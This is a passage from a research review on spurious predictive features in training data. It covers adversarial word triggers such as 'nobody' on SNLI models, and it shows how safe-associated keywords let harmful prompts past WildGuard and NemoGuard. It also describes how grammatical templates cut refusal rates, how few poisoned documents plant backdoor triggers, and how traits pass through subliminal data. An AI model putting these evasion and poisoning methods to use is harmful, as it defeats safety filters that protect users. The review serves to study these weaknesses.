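PMI(w, c) = log₂ [p(w, c) / (p(w) · p(c))] = log₂ [p(c | w) / p(c)]

The pointwise mutual information (PMI) between a word and a label is zero if the two are unrelated, and each additional bit means the label is twice as probable given the word. Suppose a word occurs 300 times, 240 of them with the same label, and a third of all examples have that label. Then p(c | w) is 0.8, p(c) is 1/3, and the PMI is log₂ 2.4, or about 1.26 bits.

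PMI does not account for the amount of evidence. A word that occurs three times, always with the same label, has a PMI of log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, though this could easily be chance. To correct for this, Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to every count before computing PMI. That cuts the rare word's score to about 0.03 bits and the more common word's to about 0.77, if its other 60 occurrences are split evenly.

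Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, replaced the ranking with a significance test. If a word has no connection with the label, the share p̂ of its n occurrences that have a given label should be close to p₀, which is 1/3 for SNLI. The test statistic is

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

For the word that occurs 300 times, z = (0.8 − 0.333) / 0.0272, or about 17. Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words, so they divided their significance level of 0.01 by 28,000, which puts the threshold at a z of about 5. The two measures can disagree sharply, as three hypothetical words show:

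| Times the word occurs | Share with its favoured label | PMI (bits) | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 1.58 | 2.4 |
| 300 | 80% | 1.26 | 17.1 |
| 30,000 | 36% | 0.11 | 9.8 |

The last word ranks near the bottom by PMI, but the test clearly flags it. Gardner and colleagues found many such words in SNLI. The words "for" and "to" have the highest z values for the neutral label, and "there" has the highest for entailment.

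To test whether models use these weak signals, Gardner and colleagues gave trained models single-word inputs. They compared the 50 words with the highest z for a label against the 50 with the lowest. A model trained on SNLI gave the label a higher probability for the high-z words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. For a model trained on a dataset about a hundredth of the size, the gap was only 2.2 points. They caution that one-word inputs are unnatural and may not reflect how a model treats the same words in a sentence.

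They also offer a simple account of how such patterns arise. Suppose a task has two labels and a writer draws examples from an unbiased pool. Whenever a certain word appears with the label the writer does not associate with it, the writer discards the example with probability r and draws again. Among the remaining examples that contain the word, the favoured label's share is then 1/(2 − r), or two thirds if r is one half. Collecting more data from the same writers does not change this share but makes the bias easier to detect, so a very large dataset can have more detectable artefacts than a small one.

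Gardner and colleagues go further and argue that in any task requiring language understanding, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious, because meaning comes from combining words. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) objects that these correlations are not all equivalent. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) separates features that are irrelevant to the label from features that the label partly depends on. For example, adding "not" to a hypothesis will often change the right answer, so a model that reacts to "not" is relying too heavily on a relevant word. Mentioning a cat usually has no bearing on the answer, so a model that reacts to "cat" has learned an accidental correlation in the dataset.

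### Answering without reading the premise

Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on SNLI hypotheses without the premises, using only words and pairs of adjacent words as features. It labelled 67.0% of the test examples correctly, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common label. On MultiNLI, a similar dataset with more varied text, it scored 53.9% and 52.3% on the two test sets, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

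The patterns come from shortcuts that many crowd workers took when writing the hypotheses. Each worker saw a photo caption and wrote one sentence for each label. For an entailed sentence, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal". For a neutral one, they added a purpose or a cause. For a contradiction, they used words such as "nobody" and "no", or said the people in the picture were sleeping. Mentions of cats are associated with contradiction, probably because so many captions describe dogs. The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits, since their sample entailment was "There are animals outdoors."

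The classifier seems to have reached 67% accuracy by adding up many weak clues, much as an image classifier can average many weak measurements. The five words most strongly tied to contradiction each occur in only 0.1% to 3.2% of the contradictory hypotheses, so no single word explains the result. Sentence length also helps, because half of the hypotheses with 12 or more tokens are neutral.

Models that read both sentences also did better when the hypothesis alone was enough to predict the label. Gururangan and colleagues split the test set into examples that the hypothesis-only classifier got right and examples it got wrong. The best of three models that read both sentences scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. Some examples in the second group may be harder for other reasons, so the gap is not an exact measure of reliance on artefacts.

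Recent work still finds the same words. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), a hypothesis-only model's top clues for contradiction were "not", "nobody", "no" and "never". The model's average confidence was 0.84 for contradiction, 0.62 for neutral and 0.58 for entailment.

### Triggers found by search match the counts

Wallace and colleagues searched for single words that, when added to the start of any hypothesis, would make SNLI models fail. The search used the gradients of two models with different architectures, ESIM and Decomposable Attention, and did not use the word counts. They tested transfer on a third model that was not used in the search. Adding "nobody" cut accuracy on entailment examples from 89.5% to 0.03% on ESIM, from 89.5% to 0.15% on Decomposable Attention, and from 90.9% to 0.5% on the third model. Decomposable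 Attention classified 99.4% of these examples as contradictions.

"Nobody" also has the highest PMI with contradiction of any word in the dataset. Wallace and colleagues list ten triggers for each target label. All ten that push towards contradiction and eight of the ten that push towards neutral are above the 97th percentile by PMI. The entailment triggers tend to have lower PMI, with half below the 90th percentile and "conspicuous" at the 22nd.

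They then reversed the test by taking words with high PMI for contradiction from the dataset and placing them in front of entailed hypotheses. Decomposable Attention's accuracy fell to 2.26% with "no", 1.45% with "tv" and 3.77% with "naked". Words chosen by counting worked about as well as words found by searching a model, which an adversarial bug would not explain.

The table gives the average loss of accuracy, in percentage points, for the five best triggers against each correct label.

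| Correct label | ESIM (used in the search) | Decomposable Attention (used in the search) | Third model (not used) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 88.7 | 89.0 | 90.3 |
| Neutral | 80.9 | 63.7 | 64.1 |
| Contradiction | 8.0 | 18.2 | 19.4 |

The triggers reduced the third model's performance as much as that of the models they came from. But this is a lenient test of transfer, because the third model is Decomposable Attention with different embeddings, trained on the same dataset.

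Contradiction examples are hard to attack, and researchers have proposed two reasons. Wallace and colleagues suspect that models predict entailment mainly when the two sentences share many words, and a fixed trigger cannot add words from every premise. Verma and Agarwal (2024), in *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks*, point out that contradictory hypotheses contain more words that predict their label, so a model can still recognise them after an attacker adds a word associated with another label. Both explanations rely on patterns in the dataset, and both could be right.

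It is less clear whether a trigger such as "nobody" meets the text definition of an adversarial change. One altered hypothesis in Verma and Agarwal's paper reads "nobody a woman makes a purchase from a vendor outside." Many readers would probably ignore the stray word, but some might take it as a garbled negation. Neither team reports asking people to relabel the altered examples. Triggers such as "tv" and "cats" fit the definition more clearly, because they can hardly turn an entailed sentence into a contradiction.

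Transfer was weaker on SQuAD, a dataset where a model must find the answer to a question in a paragraph. Wallace and colleagues inserted a chosen wrong answer into the paragraph, surrounded by trigger words, and counted how often the model picked it. Triggers found on one model succeeded 32–48% of the time on that model and 4–50% of the time on three others. Removing some tokens from one trigger raised its success on another model from 49.7% to 72.9%, so those tokens had been overfitted to the source model. Word statistics only partly explained the triggers. "Because" is the word most typical of text just before the answer to a "why" question, but other trigger words never appeared near the relevant kind of answer in the data. Triggers built from the most predictive words did only slightly better than inserting the wrong answer alone.

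Transfer was thus nearly complete where the triggers matched predictive words in the data and inconsistent where they did not, as the shared-feature hypothesis predicts. But the two tasks also differ in difficulty, since making a model choose one exact phrase is harder than making it choose one of three labels.

In *MINIMAL*, Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021) found triggers without using any data. They generated artificial inputs that a trained model assigned to a label with high confidence, then searched for triggers that worked on those inputs. On SNLI, this again produced "nobody", which reduced entailment accuracy from 91% to 0.06% on ESIM, the source model, and from 90.3% to 0.18% on Decomposable Attention. The trigger "orangutan" barely transferred. It cut accuracy on neutral examples from 88% to 12% on ESIM, but only from about 80% to 75% on Decomposable Attention.

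Singla and colleagues conclude that one can obtain the same triggers from a dataset or from a model trained on it. Their evidence is good for the best triggers but weaker in general. The words in the artificial SNLI inputs averaged only between the 68th and 71st percentiles by PMI for their label, while random words would average about the 50th. The models had evidently learned the dataset's artefacts, along with much that PMI does not capture.

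### Changing the data, and weakening the search

If artefacts cause the vulnerability, removing them from the training data should remove it too, but this is hard to test cleanly. Gururangan and colleagues point out that deleting every contradiction with the word "no" would leave "no" mostly in neutral and entailed examples, creating a new artefact. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) makes the more general point that too little balancing leaves spurious correlations in place, while too much removes useful information.

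Verma and Agarwal tried a more limited change. They trained ELECTRA-small, a transformer, on SNLI and attacked it with triggers found on ESIM. They then trained it further on 6,000 examples. Half of these had triggers in front of the hypothesis, spread evenly across the labels so that no trigger would predict a label. The table shows the percentage of examples the model labelled correctly.

| Test | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
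|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining, no added word | 90.2 | 86.7 | 91.1 |
| Before retraining, random word added | 71.2 | 84.0 | 91.6 |
| Before retraining, trigger added | 25.8 | 25.8 | 83.6 |
| After retraining, no added word | 88.9 | 84.8 | 91.2 |
| After retraining, trigger added | 90.1 | 87.5 | 92.0 |

The random words, which serve as a control, lower the model's entailment score by 19 points, so part of a trigger's effect is that a stray word makes an entailed sentence look less entailed. The triggers lower the score by another 45 points. ELECTRA also differs from ESIM in design much more than the other models in these transfer tests do, so this result is better evidence of transfer than the near-total failures of models more similar to ESIM.

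The recovery after retraining is consistent with the model having relied on a correlation in the data until that correlation was removed. But the retraining and the test used the same triggers, so the model may only have learned to ignore those words, or to ignore the first word of a hypothesis. The retrained model was also slightly more accurate with triggers than without them for all three labels, which may be noise or may mean that it learned to associate some triggers with the right answer.

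A stricter test searches for new triggers after each round of retraining. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this with a classifier of film reviews in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*. At first, triggers cut its accuracy on negative reviews to 3.0%. After 100 rounds of attack and retraining, the best version reached 48.8% accuracy under attack and 83.9% on ordinary reviews. Retraining helped a good deal, but the search could still find triggers that worked.

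Arockiaraj and colleagues also compared several ways of choosing triggers. The next table gives the model's accuracy in per cent, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. The last two columns are for SNLI and use one-word triggers, while the triggers for reviews are three words long.

| How the trigger was chosen | Positive reviews | Negative reviews | Entailment, pushed towards contradiction | Contradiction, pushed towards entailment |
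|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 91.0 | 89.3 | 91.0 | 79.5 |
| By hand | 37.8 | 47.2 | 5.1 | 69.6 |
| Frequent words in reviews with the opposite label | 38.1 | 44.2 | not tested | not tested |
| Best of a random sample of words | 11.3 | 20.3 | 0.6 | 66.7 |
| Nearest word after one small gradient step | 68.0 | 39.0 | 0.06 | 66.7 |
| Full gradient search | 8.6 | 9.3 | 0.12 | 66.1 |

For entailment, almost any method finds a word that sharply lowers accuracy. The hand-picked word "except" is nearly enough to break the models, and the best word from a random sample does about as well as one from a full search. Words that break these models must therefore be common. Broad patterns in the dataset explain this more easily than a rare flaw that only a precise search could find. The random sample is not a true baseline, though, because Arockiaraj and colleagues kept the words that did the most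 damage. With Verma and Agarwal's unselected random words, entailment accuracy was still 71.2%.

The film-review results are weaker evidence because the triggers included opinion words such as "lifeless" and "captivating", which might also change a reader's judgment of the review. Wallace and colleagues had excluded such words from their own search on film reviews, and their three-word trigger still cut accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%.

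### Keywords in safety classifiers

A similar weakness appears in safety classifiers, which screen prompts for harmful requests before a chatbot answers them. *Shortcut Learning in Safety* (Tasawong, Laosaengpha et al., 2025) measured which words predict "safe" and "harmful" in the training data of two classifiers, WildGuard and Nvidia's NemoGuard. The measure was local mutual information, which multiplies PMI by the joint probability p(w, c) and so gives more weight to common words. In WildGuard's data, the strongest signs of a safe prompt were the question mark and the words "I", "What", "How" and "can". Safe examples were mostly questions, while harmful ones tended to be commands, probably because a language model had written many of them following a pattern.

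WildGuard and NemoGuard both rejected meaningless lists of words more often when the lists contained words associated with "harmful" than when the words were random, and the difference grew with the number of such words. When words associated with "safe" were added to 683 harmful prompts, the number of prompts each classifier wrongly accepted rose with the number of added words, reaching 20 for WildGuard and 135 for NemoGuard. WildGuard therefore does rely on keywords, but they rarely change its decision on a clearly harmful request.

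Tasawong and colleagues also tried to remove the effect of keywords by subtracting a share of the classifier's output on a shuffled version of each prompt from its output on the original. Shuffling the words destroys most of the meaning but keeps the vocabulary. With the largest correction for harmful keywords, the proportion of rejected prompts that were harmful rose from 69.2% to 75.0% across six benchmarks, but the proportion of harmful prompts caught fell from 93.6% to 86.3%. The keywords had helped the classifier catch harmful prompts as well as leading it to reject harmless ones, as expected of features that are useful but unreliable.

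These experiments tested each classifier only on keywords from its own training data, so they did not measure transfer. The two sets of keywords seem to differ considerably. Among the safe prompts in the XSTest benchmark, an average of 29.4% of words are on WildGuard's "safe" list and 13.2% are on its "harmful" list. With NemoGuard's lists, the figures are nearly reversed, at 15.8% and 29.9%. If the classifiers rely on these words, an attack built on one classifier's keywords might well fail on the other, even though both classifiers started from language models pre-trained on web text.

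*The Illusion of Intent* reports a related problem with probes, simple classifiers that use a language model's internal activations to detect harmful prompts. When the experimenters removed the telltale words, the probes' score on a standard measure of ranking fell from a perfect 1.0 to below 0.10. Random guessing would score 0.5, so the probes usually ranked harmless prompts as more harmful than harmful ones.

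### From labelled datasets to web text

The SNLI results are the clearest support for the shared-feature hypothesis in text. They link a measured pattern in the data to a trigger that causes wrong answers in one model and similar failures in other models trained on that data. But none of these experiments varied how much training data the models shared. Some attacks on text classifiers also transfer less well. *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (2021) found only moderate transfer between classifiers of Yelp reviews when the attack replaced words with synonyms.

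The patterns also come in large part from how people built the dataset. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a survey, notes that negation is correlated with contradiction in crowdsourced data but not in text written under more natural conditions. Crowd workers wrote SNLI sentences to fit three labels, and web text is not written that way, so the SNLI results cannot show which strings a language model learns to treat as predictive from web text.

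Some evidence suggests that these word habits extend beyond one dataset. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) describes inference examples written by language models instead of crowd workers. Two hypothesis-only classifiers trained on SNLI scored 64% and 72% on SNLI, but 82% and 88% on examples written by GPT-4. Classifiers trained on one language model's examples also did much better on other models' examples than on SNLI. Language models therefore seem to share some of these habits, whether they come from similar web text, SNLI itself or each other's outputs. However, the study concerns what models write, and a model that writes predictably may not be easy to fool with the same words.

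A larger difference is that people can read these triggers and, once they know how the dataset was made, often understand why they work. "Nobody" suggests a contradiction, and a sentence about a cat contradicts a caption about a dog. The strings that GCG finds usually can't be explained this way. Wallace and colleagues saw the same contrast. Their search found ordinary words for SNLI but a nonsensical string for GPT-2, and they had no table of labels and word counts to explain that string.

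## Meaningless but predictive strings in web-scale training text

In SNLI, researchers could count how often each word appears with each label. Web text has no labels, so in pre-training the next token serves as the label. The model's error on a token is −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Anything in the preceding text that raises p on average lowers the error.

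Suppose, hypothetically, that a fragment of page code raises the chance of one particular next token from 30% to 90%. A model that uses the fragment saves, on average,

0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.3) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.7) ≈ 1.15 bits

each time the fragment occurs. If it occurs once per million tokens, the average error over the whole corpus falls by only about a millionth of a bit. Training rewards even very rare patterns, but weakly, and only experiments can show whether models learn them.

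The feature is non-robust because deleting the fragment would not change what the page means to a reader. Using it is reasonable when the model is continuing web pages, since pages built from the same template continue in the same way. If the association persists when someone puts the same fragment after a question to a chatbot, using it becomes a mistake.

### Boilerplate, templates and runs of punctuation

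Web text contains many strings that mean little and recur in nearly identical surroundings. *The Pile* (2021), which introduced an open training corpus of the same name, counts every 13-item sequence in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The most common are decorative rows of symbols. A row of hyphens occurs 11 million times, a row of asterisks 5.8 million times and a row of exclamation marks 1.1 million times. Badly formatted HTML codes occur around 264,000 times and standard menu text from forum software around 180,000 times. Even the thousandth most common sequence occurs about 20,000 times.

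*What's In My Big Data?* (2023) examines ten corpora and finds similar material in whole documents. One login notice appears 1.8 million times in OSCAR, a multilingual web corpus. C4, a cleaned English corpus from Google, has no exact duplicates but contains large groups of pages, each generated from one template, such as phone-lookup pages that differ only in the number. It also contains many documents that rearrange the same keywords, probably to attract search engines.

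These keyword documents look a little like the output of an adversarial search, but the resemblance is weak evidence of a connection. The counts show that web text has many nearly meaningless strings with predictable surroundings. They do not show that a model uses such a string to predict anything beyond the rest of the same template. They also do not show that adversarial strings resemble the common ones; testing that requires corpus search or data attribution, which trace a string or a behaviour back to training passages.

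### How far the training corpora overlap

Different models can learn the same strings only if their training text contains them. Most large open corpora start from Common Crawl, but they sample it differently. According to *Dated Data* (2024), C4 uses a single crawl from April 2019. The Common Crawl part of the Pile uses 22 random chunks out of 3,679, from crawls between 2013 and 2020. RefinedWeb, the corpus behind the Falcon models, draws on crawls from 2008 to February 2023.

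Tokpanov, Glorioso and colleagues (2024), in *Zyda-2*, measured the overlap among four English corpora while merging them. They treated two documents as duplicates if their sets of 25-character sequences were roughly 85% the same. When a document appeared in several corpora, they kept the copy from the corpus they ranked highest.

| Corpus, in order of rank | Trillions of tokens before | Trillions of tokens after | Share removed |
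|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.319 | 1.319 | none, by the ranking rule |
| DCLM | 3.850 | 3.348 | 13% |
| Zyda-1 | 1.056 | 0.937 | 11% |
| Dolma, Common Crawl part | 1.209 | 0.969 | 20% |

The overlap is smaller than the corpora's common origin might suggest, partly because FineWeb-Edu is filtered to keep mainly educational pages.

Overlap also depends on the direction of the comparison. *FinGPT* (2023) compares two Finnish corpora from Common Crawl. The second contains 65% of the web addresses in the first, but the first contains only 29% of those in the second. So the second must have about 2.2 times as many addresses, and the shared ones make up about a quarter of all the distinct addresses in the two combined. The text can differ even when the address is shared. In a sample of such pages, 73% of the five-word sequences in the first corpus's version also appeared in the second's,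 and 84% of those in the second's version appeared in the first's.

The shared text can still be large in absolute terms. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) reports that two Turkish web corpora from independent teams share 9.19 billion tokens across 13.3 million documents. Some corpora also contain others. *Zyda* (2024) attributes many of the duplicates between C4 and SlimPajama to SlimPajama's parent corpus having included C4.

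The shared-feature hypothesis requires only shared patterns, and two corpora can share patterns without sharing any pages. For example, both could contain thousands of pages made with the same forum software. Page overlap therefore probably understates how many boilerplate strings appear in both models' training data. Page overlap is also known only for open corpora, because most companies do not disclose their training data.

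### Patterns that classifiers detect and people miss

Some regularities in web text are hard for people to see. In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) trained a 160-million-parameter transformer to tell which corpus a passage came from. It was right about 88% of the time on passages from C4 and FineWeb, two general web corpora with similar filtering. Two machine-learning researchers studied examples from both corpora and then averaged 63% on 100 new passages, compared with 50% for guessing. Two people are a very small sample, but the gap between them and the model is wide.

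To find out what the classifier was using, Mansour and Heckel changed the passages and trained a new classifier each time.

| Version of the C4 and FineWeb passages | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original text | 87.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini rewrites each sentence, keeping the format | 83.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini rewrites the passage freely | 79.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini rewrites it and drops unneeded formatting | 66.0% |
| Original words, with line breaks, lists and special characters removed | 72.4% |
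| Word frequencies only | 63.5% |

No single property explains the result. Layout matters a good deal, but vocabulary and subject matter also differ. The rewriting tests come close to testing robustness as defined for text, because they change the wording while trying to preserve the content. However, they use a new classifier trained on rewritten passages. Showing that the original features were non-robust would require testing the original classifier on rewritten passages.

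Language models evidently learn these regularities during pre-training too, even though people would struggle to notice them. Mansour and Heckel generated text from three models, each pre-trained on a different corpus, starting from a single token. A classifier trained only on the original corpora identified the right corpus for 89.15% of the generated passages, compared with 89.76% of real ones.

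This supports the claim that web text contains predictive patterns people do not recognise, but it limits the claim that separately trained models learn the same ones. If all web corpora had the same patterns, a classifier could not tell them apart. Mansour and Heckel also trained small language models on each corpus and compared their perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average error in bits. On RefinedWeb text, a model trained on C4 had a perplexity of 46.1, while one trained on RefinedWeb had 35.1, a difference of log₂(46.1/35.1), or about 0.39 bits per token. On C4 text, the RefinedWeb model was worse than the C4 model by only about 0.17 bits per token. Some of this is due to ordinary differences in subject matter, so the figures do not show exactly how much the hidden patterns contribute.

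Distillation also makes models' writing harder to tell apart. A strong classifier distinguished GPT-4o's answers from a small Qwen model's 97.4% of the time. After the Qwen model had trained on 30,000 of GPT-4o's answers, the classifier's accuracy fell to 79.8%.

### Sentence patterns tied to subject areas

A feature can also be a grammatical pattern with no fixed words. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) studies syntactic templates, which are sequences of word classes, such as an adverb followed by a verb and a proper noun. If questions about geography mostly follow one template in the training data, a model can infer the topic from the template. The template is a non-robust feature because a paraphrase can change it while preserving the meaning.

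Shaib and colleagues fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo-2, an open language model, on 21,606 facts from a database built on Wikipedia. The facts covered 17 relations, such as a person's birthplace or a book's author, and each relation had its own template. The templates used neutral wording, similar to "X has an association with Y", so that only the grammar and the names would indicate the relation. They then tested how often the models completed the facts correctly when the prompt used the right template or one from another subject area.

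| Wording of the prompt | 1B, right template | 1B, other template | 7B, right template | 7B, other template | 13B, right template | 13B, other template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.43 | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonyms | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words of the same classes | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
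| Paraphrase with different grammar | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

With the right template, replacing words with their opposites barely changed the answers, so the models made little use of those words' meanings. A template from another subject area cut accuracy by about half. The wrong template seems to have actively misled the 7B and 13B models, since they did much better on paraphrases, whose wording was also unfamiliar. For the 1B model, the difference between the paraphrases and the wrong template was small.

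But grammar alone was not enough. With random words in the right template, accuracy was at most 0.24. Shaib and colleagues give an example of a model answering "France" to the nonsensical question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", but such answers seem to be the exception, given the average accuracies.

Shaib and colleagues also looked for the effect in models that other teams had trained, using tasks from FlanV2, a public collection of instructions with fixed templates. When they replaced words in a sentiment task with synonyms, OLMo-2-7B scored 0.85 on prompts with in-domain templates and 0.48 on the rest. GPT-4o scored 0.69 and 0.36. This evidence is weaker than it looks because they counted a template as in-domain if the model had answered correctly with its original wording. A model that fails on a prompt will often fail on a near-copy of it, whatever the reason, so some drop was almost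 certain. They also say they could not confirm whether GPT-4o was trained on FlanV2.

The same paper links templates to refusals. OLMo-2-7B-Instruct refused 40% of 1,000 harmful requests, but only 2.5% when Shaib and colleagues put an instruction from a reasoning dataset that contains no refusals before each request. That instruction also tells the model to do a different task, which may explain some of the fall. A version with random words in the same grammatical pattern gave no such instruction and still lowered the rate to 21.5%. However, the random-word version raised the rate to 54.9% when placed after the request, and the original wording of a mathematics template raised it in either position.

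A pattern from one part of the training data can weaken refusals, but not consistently. In all these experiments, the patterns came from fine-tuning data, where a few templates dominate. Web text is much more varied, and a template there would rarely predict one subject so reliably.

### Tokens that the training text left out

Other strings cause odd behaviour because they rarely appear in the training text. Developers usually fix a model's vocabulary before training, using a sample of text that may differ from the training text. A username that appears in thousands of forum posts in the sample can become a single token. If the developers then filter those posts out of the training text, the token almost never appears in training and the model cannot learn a useful representation of it. When a prompt contains the token, the model may misread it or produce something unrelated. *Fishing for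 Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) is about detecting such under-trained tokens automatically.

An under-trained token predicts nothing in the training data, so it is not a non-robust feature. But GCG can choose from the whole vocabulary, and a string that contains such a token might work because the model was barely trained on it. Transfer would then depend on whether the other model has the same token and was also barely trained on it. Two models with the same tokenizer might both fail on the string even if their training texts had little in common, while a model that splits it into ordinary tokens would probably be unaffected.

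### Strings planted in the training data

Data poisoning means deliberately inserting training examples that teach a model a chosen behaviour. If the model shows the behaviour only when a certain string is present, it has a backdoor, and the string is the trigger. Wallace and colleagues found their triggers by searching trained models, whereas poisoning experiments plant a meaningless predictive string in the training data and test whether models learn it.

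In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pre-trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then had the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. A successfully poisoned model would write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

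The attack's success was measured by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output, with a rise of 50 considered a noticeable breakdown. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. With 100, the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest, yet they worked about equally well. Success depended on the number of poisoned documents, and the amount of clean text made little difference.

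Souly and colleagues found similar results in two further experiments. In the first, they resumed the training of Pythia-6.9B, an open model, from its halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Slightly altered versions of the trigger usually did not cause the switch, and further training on clean text weakened the backdoor slowly. In the second, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data.

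These results remove one objection to the shared-feature hypothesis, that models would not learn a string that is rare in a huge corpus. In the pre-training runs, one string affected every model trained on at least 250 of the poisoned documents, even though nobody had optimised it against those models. Models can therefore be vulnerable to the same meaningless string just because it was in their training data. The models had similar architectures and training procedures, so the experiment does not show whether very different models would have learned the string as easily.

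But planted triggers show that models can learn such strings, not that natural text contains many of them. Souly and colleagues made the association as clear as possible by following the trigger with gibberish in every poisoned document. Some natural strings are probably common enough to be learned, since the thousandth most common sequence in Common Crawl occurs about 80 times as often as the trigger did in the 250-document runs. The harder requirement is that the string also predict something that would matter in a chatbot's reply, such as agreement to a request, whereas a row of hyphens mostly predicts more hyphens.

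### Hidden signals that belong to a model

Training data can also carry a signal that only certain models can pick up, an effect that Cloud and colleagues (2025) called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) summarises the standard experiment. Experimenters instruct a teacher model to love cats and then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers and fine-tune a student model on the rest, without the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the student then often names the cat.

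The effect occurs mainly when the teacher and the student started from the same weights. Cloud and colleagues explain this by the way gradients line up, and a simplified calculation shows the idea. Let J be the matrix that converts a small change in the weights into the resulting change in the model's outputs on the training examples. If the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting point by d, its outputs differ by Jd. A student that takes one small step to reduce its squared distance from those outputs changes its weights by ηJᵀJd, where η is the step size. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is

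d · (ηJᵀJd) = η‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

Whatever the training examples are about, the student therefore never moves opposite to the teacher's change, and usually moves partly along it. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so the guarantee no longer holds. The calculation applies only loosely to the number experiments, because the teacher in those experiments usually has a special prompt rather than altered weights.

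Subliminal learning is also sensitive to context. In one experiment, Nief and colleagues trained some students with Qwen's default system prompt, the standing instruction that comes before the user's message. The best of these students mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the same prompt, 19.9% with a ChatGPT system prompt, and 12.9% with no system prompt. The untrained model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. Much of the effect depended on how the student processed the word "Qwen" in the prompt, which had become a kind of trigger without anyone planting it.

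Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of a small LoRA add-on, and concluded that it is an artefact of LoRA. That conclusion is probably too strong. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) obtained the effect with every size of LoRA add-on they tried on a Gemma model. They also obtained it when they trained all the weights, though it later faded in most of those runs.

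This kind of signal fits poorly with the shared-feature hypothesis because it depends on the particular model as well as the data. The number lists pass on a love of cats to students with the same starting weights as the teacher, but have little effect on other models. If adversarial strings exploited signals like this, they would transfer among models fine-tuned from the same base and mostly fail on models from other companies.

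Other hidden signals do cross between model families. Draganov and colleagues had teacher models with a bias, such as a fondness for the United Kingdom, write short answers to ordinary questions, then removed every explicit mention of the topic. Unrelated models trained on the answers still picked up the bias, according to *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (Jürß and Liò, 2026). To find what was left in the text, Jürß and Liò converted each answer into a vector that represents its meaning, subtracted the vectors of unbiased answers to the same questions, and averaged the differences over the whole dataset. They then searched a large list of topics for the 20 nearest to this average and checked whether any was related to the bias.

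When Jürß and Liò used an unbiased copy of the teacher for comparison, a related topic appeared for 97% of the biases, with false matches in 7% of comparisons. When they used other models instead, the figures were 57% and 11%. For one GPT-4.1 dataset biased towards the UK, the nearest words included "telly" and "bloke". No single answer revealed the bias, but the dataset as a whole leaned towards related vocabulary. The datasets consisted entirely of biased answers, so a bias in a small part of a web corpus would be harder to find.

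Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, propose a general explanation. They start from ordinary preference data, in which each prompt p has a better response r⁺ and a worse one r⁻. For a system prompt s that describes some behaviour, they define

Δ(r) = log P(r | s, p) − log P(r | p)

which measures how much more likely the response becomes under that system prompt. They rank the pairs by Δ(r⁺) − Δ(r⁻) and keep only the highest-scoring ones. Students trained on these pairs can acquire the behaviour without ever seeing s. For example, a student can start answering in Spanish although the dataset contains no Spanish.

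Aden-Ali and colleagues suggest that log P(r | s, p) is close to the inner product of two vectors, one for the prompt p and response r and one for the system prompt s. Most examples then have a tiny positive or negative correlation with any given behaviour. These correlations can largely cancel in the full dataset, but they add up in a subset chosen for its positive correlations.

The selected data work on models from different families. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) confirms that training on them strengthens the intended trait more than training on a random sample does, and describes a search that recovers readable prompts reflecting the trait from the selected data. Unlike the number lists, the signals that cross between families in both lines of work have a theme that a suitable analysis can recover. This fits the view that models share fragments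 of meaning better than the view that they share meaningless strings. However, the comparison covers only a few artificial datasets, and in each case a model generated or selected the examples.

### Why counting a string is not enough

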